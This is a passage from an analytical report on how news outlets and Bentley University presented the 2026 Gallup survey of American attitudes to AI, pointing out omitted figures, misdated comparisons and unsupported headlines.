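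Re-interviewing the same people can also reveal more, because it shows who changed their mind and what else changed for them. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose, while their average scores fell from 3.45 to 3.17 for negative attitudes to AI and from 3.84 to 3.65 for positive attitudes. Both falls are much larger than would be expected by chance.

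People in this group came to rely on AI more, while their positive and negative feelings about it both weakened. This is evidence against the idea that regular use makes people dislike AI, but 114 people can't represent the United States, and those who stay in a study of AI use for a year may be unusual.

Most research on perceptions of AI in higher education collects data only once, according to *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which tracks attitudes at Ulster University in Northern Ireland over three survey waves.

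Fear for jobs, data centres and lost confidence in technology companies remain untested as causes of the rise in the share of people who say AI does more harm than good. Gallup is well placed to test them because its respondents come from a standing panel. It could ask the same members the same questions in two consecutive years and see whether those who began to expect job losses, or lost confidence in technology companies, also turned against AI. A third interview would help to show which opinion changed first. Something else could still have caused both changes, so Gallup would also need to give a randomly chosen part of the panel information about jobs or energy use and compare their answers with everyone else's.

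## How the poll was reported

News outlets mostly reported the survey's main percentages correctly but left out two that change how the result reads: the 52% who said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and the 40% who saw more harm than good in 2023. Two technology news sites, Decrypt and Futurism, also ran headlines saying that people like AI less as they learn more about it, which the survey didn't show.

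### Gallup's article

Gallup's article of 28 July opened with people's growing familiarity with AI, then covered harm, trust and jobs. The body was restrained, calling the fall in trust "not a large decline" and the year's changes "modest shifts". The line under the headline, about Americans turning sceptical after two years of improvement, was more strongly worded.

The article includes the 52% and 40% figures. Its running text omits the sample size and survey dates, which Gallup put on a separate research page. In 2024, Gallup included both details in the article itself and said that the sample came from a probability-based panel.

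### The first reports

A day later, Price (2026) reprinted parts of the article in *Gallup*, a post on the library news site infoDOCKET. The post kept Gallup's paragraphs on familiarity and trust and included the finding that more Americans thought AI harmful, but it cut the paragraph with the percentages on harm.

Semafor published a seven-sentence report the same day. It led with the "two years" claim, then covered the rise in the share who say AI does more harm than good and the results on young adults, jobs and trust. Its figures are all correct, but it gave no earlier figure to compare with the 27% who trust businesses on AI, so readers couldn't tell that trust had fallen since 2025 or that it was still higher than in 2023. It also left out the 2023 harm figure of 40%, so readers could easily mistake the latest one for a record high.

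These omissions were probably due to lack of space rather than carelessness. Semafor included the 6% who expect AI to increase the number of jobs. That figure isn't in the running text of Gallup's article, so Semafor's writer must have looked at a chart or the full report.

The Turkish outlet Harici led with falling trust in AI, although the question was about trust in businesses that use it. Unlike Semafor, Harici gave the survey dates, but it made more mistakes. It dated the earlier harm share of 31% to 2023, when the share was 40%. Its readers would therefore have seen an eight-point rise since 2023, although the share had fallen by one point.

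Harici also wrote that the share of people with no trust at all in businesses on AI, 31%, was not significantly lower than in 2023. It had fallen seven points from 38%, more than twice the margin of error for the change. Both of Harici's statements would be true if they referred to 2025 instead of 2023, so a single confusion about the year may explain both errors.

Harici also reports, with a smaller discrepancy, that 11% saw more good than harm in 2025. Bentley University and Gallup printed 12% in their 2025 report, which brings the three answers to 100%. Using 11% would bring them to 99%, which rounding can also produce, so Harici may have copied a figure that Gallup later rounded differently. The 12% is safer to use because Bentley and Gallup published it themselves.

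Harici's article also says that American attitudes stabilised in 2026 after two years of optimism. Gallup reported that attitudes had worsened, and no more than 13% of Americans in any year of the survey have said that AI does more good than harm. The discrepancy may come from translation. Harici also quotes the trust question as beginning "Do you trust businesses", while Gallup asked "how much" people trust them.

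The table shows which details appeared in each of five accounts of the poll. The last two rows cover Futurism's article, by Joe Wilkins, and a post by RightsTech that repeated Decrypt's headline.

| Account | 39% more harm | 52% equal amounts | 9% more good | 40% more harm in 2023 | Survey dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No | No | No | No | No |
| Semafor | Yes, as "nearly four in 10" | No | No | No | No |
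| Harici | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wilkins | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| RightsTech | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these accounts included the sample size or margin of error, and Gallup's article also left out the margin. The omission matters most for the fall in trust, which is only slightly larger than the margin of error.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to how much independent reporting there was. Ground News, a site that groups articles about the same story, counted four articles on its page *More now say AI does more harm than good*, but one was Price's reprint.

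### The headlines about knowledge

Decrypt's headline was "The More Americans Know About AI, the Less They Like It". RightsTech repeated it in August 2026 above a one-paragraph summary. The summary's only two percentages are for self-rated knowledge of AI, so it gives no figures for how much people like AI.

Futurism made the same claim on 1 August. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, noted that familiarity with AI and the harm share had both risen, and inferred that people who learn more about AI seem to want less of it in their lives.

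Gallup had reported only that both national figures rose. It treated the combination as a surprise, writing in August that Americans had grown cooler toward AI "even as" they became more familiar with it. Decrypt and Futurism instead claimed that the more familiar people are with AI, the less they like it. Two national trends can't support that claim about individuals, and Gallup's own 2024 results contradicted it.

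The same reasoning would support the opposite headline. Gallup's familiarity figures run from 2024 to 2026, and over those two years trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 23% to 27%. The margin of error on that change is about three points, so the rise is probably real. An editor could have written, with just as little evidence, that the more Americans know about AI, the more they trust businesses with it. RightsTech's readers had no way to notice this, because the summary says the familiarity comparison is with 2024 but doesn't say the trust comparison is with 2025.

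Futurism's headline goes beyond the poll in another way. The harm question is about what AI does, and someone can think AI harmful on balance while using it every day. Wilkins also wrote that the share of knowledgeable people was up "6 percent". It rose six percentage points, from 64% to 70%, or about 9%. That mistake is common and matters little here. A more serious problem is that the article describes a honeymoon with AI that is now ending, although the share who thought AI harmful on balance was just as high in 2023.

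### One set of answers, two headlines

An outlet could truthfully report that nearly four in ten Americans think AI does more harm than good, or that six in ten do not. The second version sounds like good news for AI companies, but most of those six in ten chose the middle option. The first version can also mislead, though less, because readers may assume that everyone else approves of AI.

Reporting only that 9% of Americans think AI does more good than harm can mislead in the other direction, because readers may suppose that the other 91% think it does more harm. Wilkins and Harici gave both the 39% and the 9%, so an attentive reader can at least work out that about half of the respondents are in neither group.

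A report can give all three percentages in one sentence. Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll*, which covered the 2023 wave, gave two of them, stating that around 40% saw more harm than good and 50% were split. It also mentioned tasks on which many people rated AI highly, such as customising what people see online, which 38% thought AI would do better than a human.

### Later citations

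Bentley University's media coverage page for the *Business in Society Report* lists ten articles that used the 2026 survey. Only three used the AI results. Five, including the one in The Hill, covered the falling share of Americans who think the federal government improves people's lives, and the other two were about workforce diversity and chief executives' pay. The list omits Semafor's July item on AI, so it can't be used to determine how often journalists cited each result.

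In the three articles on AI, the survey seems to have served as background to another subject:

| Outlet | Headline | Result used, according to Bentley |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes | Silicon Valley's Real AI Problem Is Not Public Relations | 9% think AI will do more good than harm |
| Epoch Times | Data Centers Are Losing 38–1 at the Ballot Box With More to Count | Americans feel less positive about AI |
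| MSN Money | While the public fears AI, these Ohio and Iowa business owners are finding relief | 49% disapprove of companies using AI to create ads |

Each result only loosely supports its headline. In Forbes, Bentley describes the 9% as evidence of a "trust gap", but the figure comes from the question on harm, and the survey has a separate question on trust. The published survey questions don't mention data centres, so the survey can't show that a general cooling toward AI explains how people voted on them. Someone can also dislike AI-made advertisements without being afraid of AI.

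Reports on earlier waves also often cited the small percentages of Americans with favourable views of AI. An older list on Bentley University's *Business in Society Report* page includes a report by the television station KLTV on two candidates in a House District 6 race. According to Bentley, KLTV cited the finding that 13% of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. That result is from 2024 and is the highest in the series.

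### Coverage when opinion improved

The largest one-year change in the harm share so far was a fall from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. Gallup's headline that year was "Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence". The article's opening paragraph was entirely negative, and the fall appeared later, under the key findings. When Bentley and Gallup announced the full report in September 2024, they led with falling support for companies speaking out on current events and mentioned AI only as one of the topics covered.

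Some trade publications reported Gallup's negative opening but left out the improvement. Auto Remarketing's *Survey*, written for the car trade, repeated Gallup's first paragraph almost word for word and wrongly told readers that consumers "appear to be getting more cautious" about companies' use of AI. The share with little or no trust in businesses on AI had fallen from 79% to 77%, and the share expecting job losses hadn't changed. HR Dive, a news site for human resources managers, did better by giving the sample size and the 56% who chose the middle option, and by quoting Gallup's statement that fewer people saw AI as harmful than a year before.

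In 2025 the harm share stayed the same and trust rose by eight points, and this time the headlines led with the good news. Bentley and Gallup called the AI chapter of that year's report "Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Grows, but Doubts Linger", and Bentley University headed its web page "More Americans trust businesses to use AI". Trade coverage was milder. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Businesses Trust of AI Ticks Up Slightly* (2025) has the relationship backwards in its title, since the public's trust in businesses had risen, not businesses' trust in AI. "Slightly" also understates the largest one-year change in trust that the survey has recorded.

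Gallup's 2024 headline was about concern, even though the harm share had fallen nine points, because Gallup wrote about the level of opinion, which was still more negative than positive. In 2026, after the harm share rose eight points, Gallup wrote about the change, and the headline was about cooling. Both headlines were accurate, but a headline about the level could have been negative in any of the four years, and one about the change would have been positive in 2024. Someone who followed the survey only through Gallup's headlines would probably have missed the fall in the harm share and then heard about its reversal.

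### Presentation to business readers

Bentley University addresses its page on the 2026 report to executives and tells them that to "regain consumers' trust" they must first understand what Americans expect from companies. The page highlights six findings, each with a comment from a Bentley professor. The first is that 79% of under-30s don't trust businesses to use AI. The university's president, E. LaBrent Chrite, adds that leaders can achieve the potential of good business only by understanding Americans' views. The page doesn't include the harm share, although it links to Gallup's article.

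Gallup's research page begins with views of business in general and gives the result on trust in businesses to use AI further down. Gallup also spread the results over several articles, including separate ones on government, public stances, diversity and advertising. It published the advertising article, by Julie Ray, on 19 August, three weeks after the one on attitudes to AI. In it, Gallup called the findings a "cautionary signal" for businesses expanding their use of AI in advertising, and suggested that how they use it may affect what consumers think of them.

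Most of the numbers in these presentations are accurate, but the presentations make the case for action look stronger than it is. The word "regain" implies that businesses once had the public's trust on AI, but the highest figure in the series is 31%. Bentley also used the most distrustful age group for its first finding, though the national share with little or no trust, 73%, would have made much the same point. Marco Marabelli's comment on young people's fears appears directly beside the 79% figure, so executives could mistake his explanation for a survey result.

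Gallup's page also wrongly describes the fall in positive views of business, from 65% to 61%, as the end of "four years of steady gains". The survey began in 2022, so there had been only three year-to-year comparisons before 2026, and in one of them the figure stayed at 63%.

The warning about advertising is plausible, but Gallup's published results show only whether people like or accept AI in advertisements. They don't show whether anyone thinks less of a company, or buys less from it, after seeing an advertisement that uses AI.

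Gallup's advice to businesses in 2024 had firmer support. Openness was picked by 57% of respondents as a way to reduce their concerns about AI, and no other step got more than 34%. Gallup concluded that companies might gain more from being open than from trying to educate the public. But the survey measured what people said would reassure them, which may differ from what actually would.
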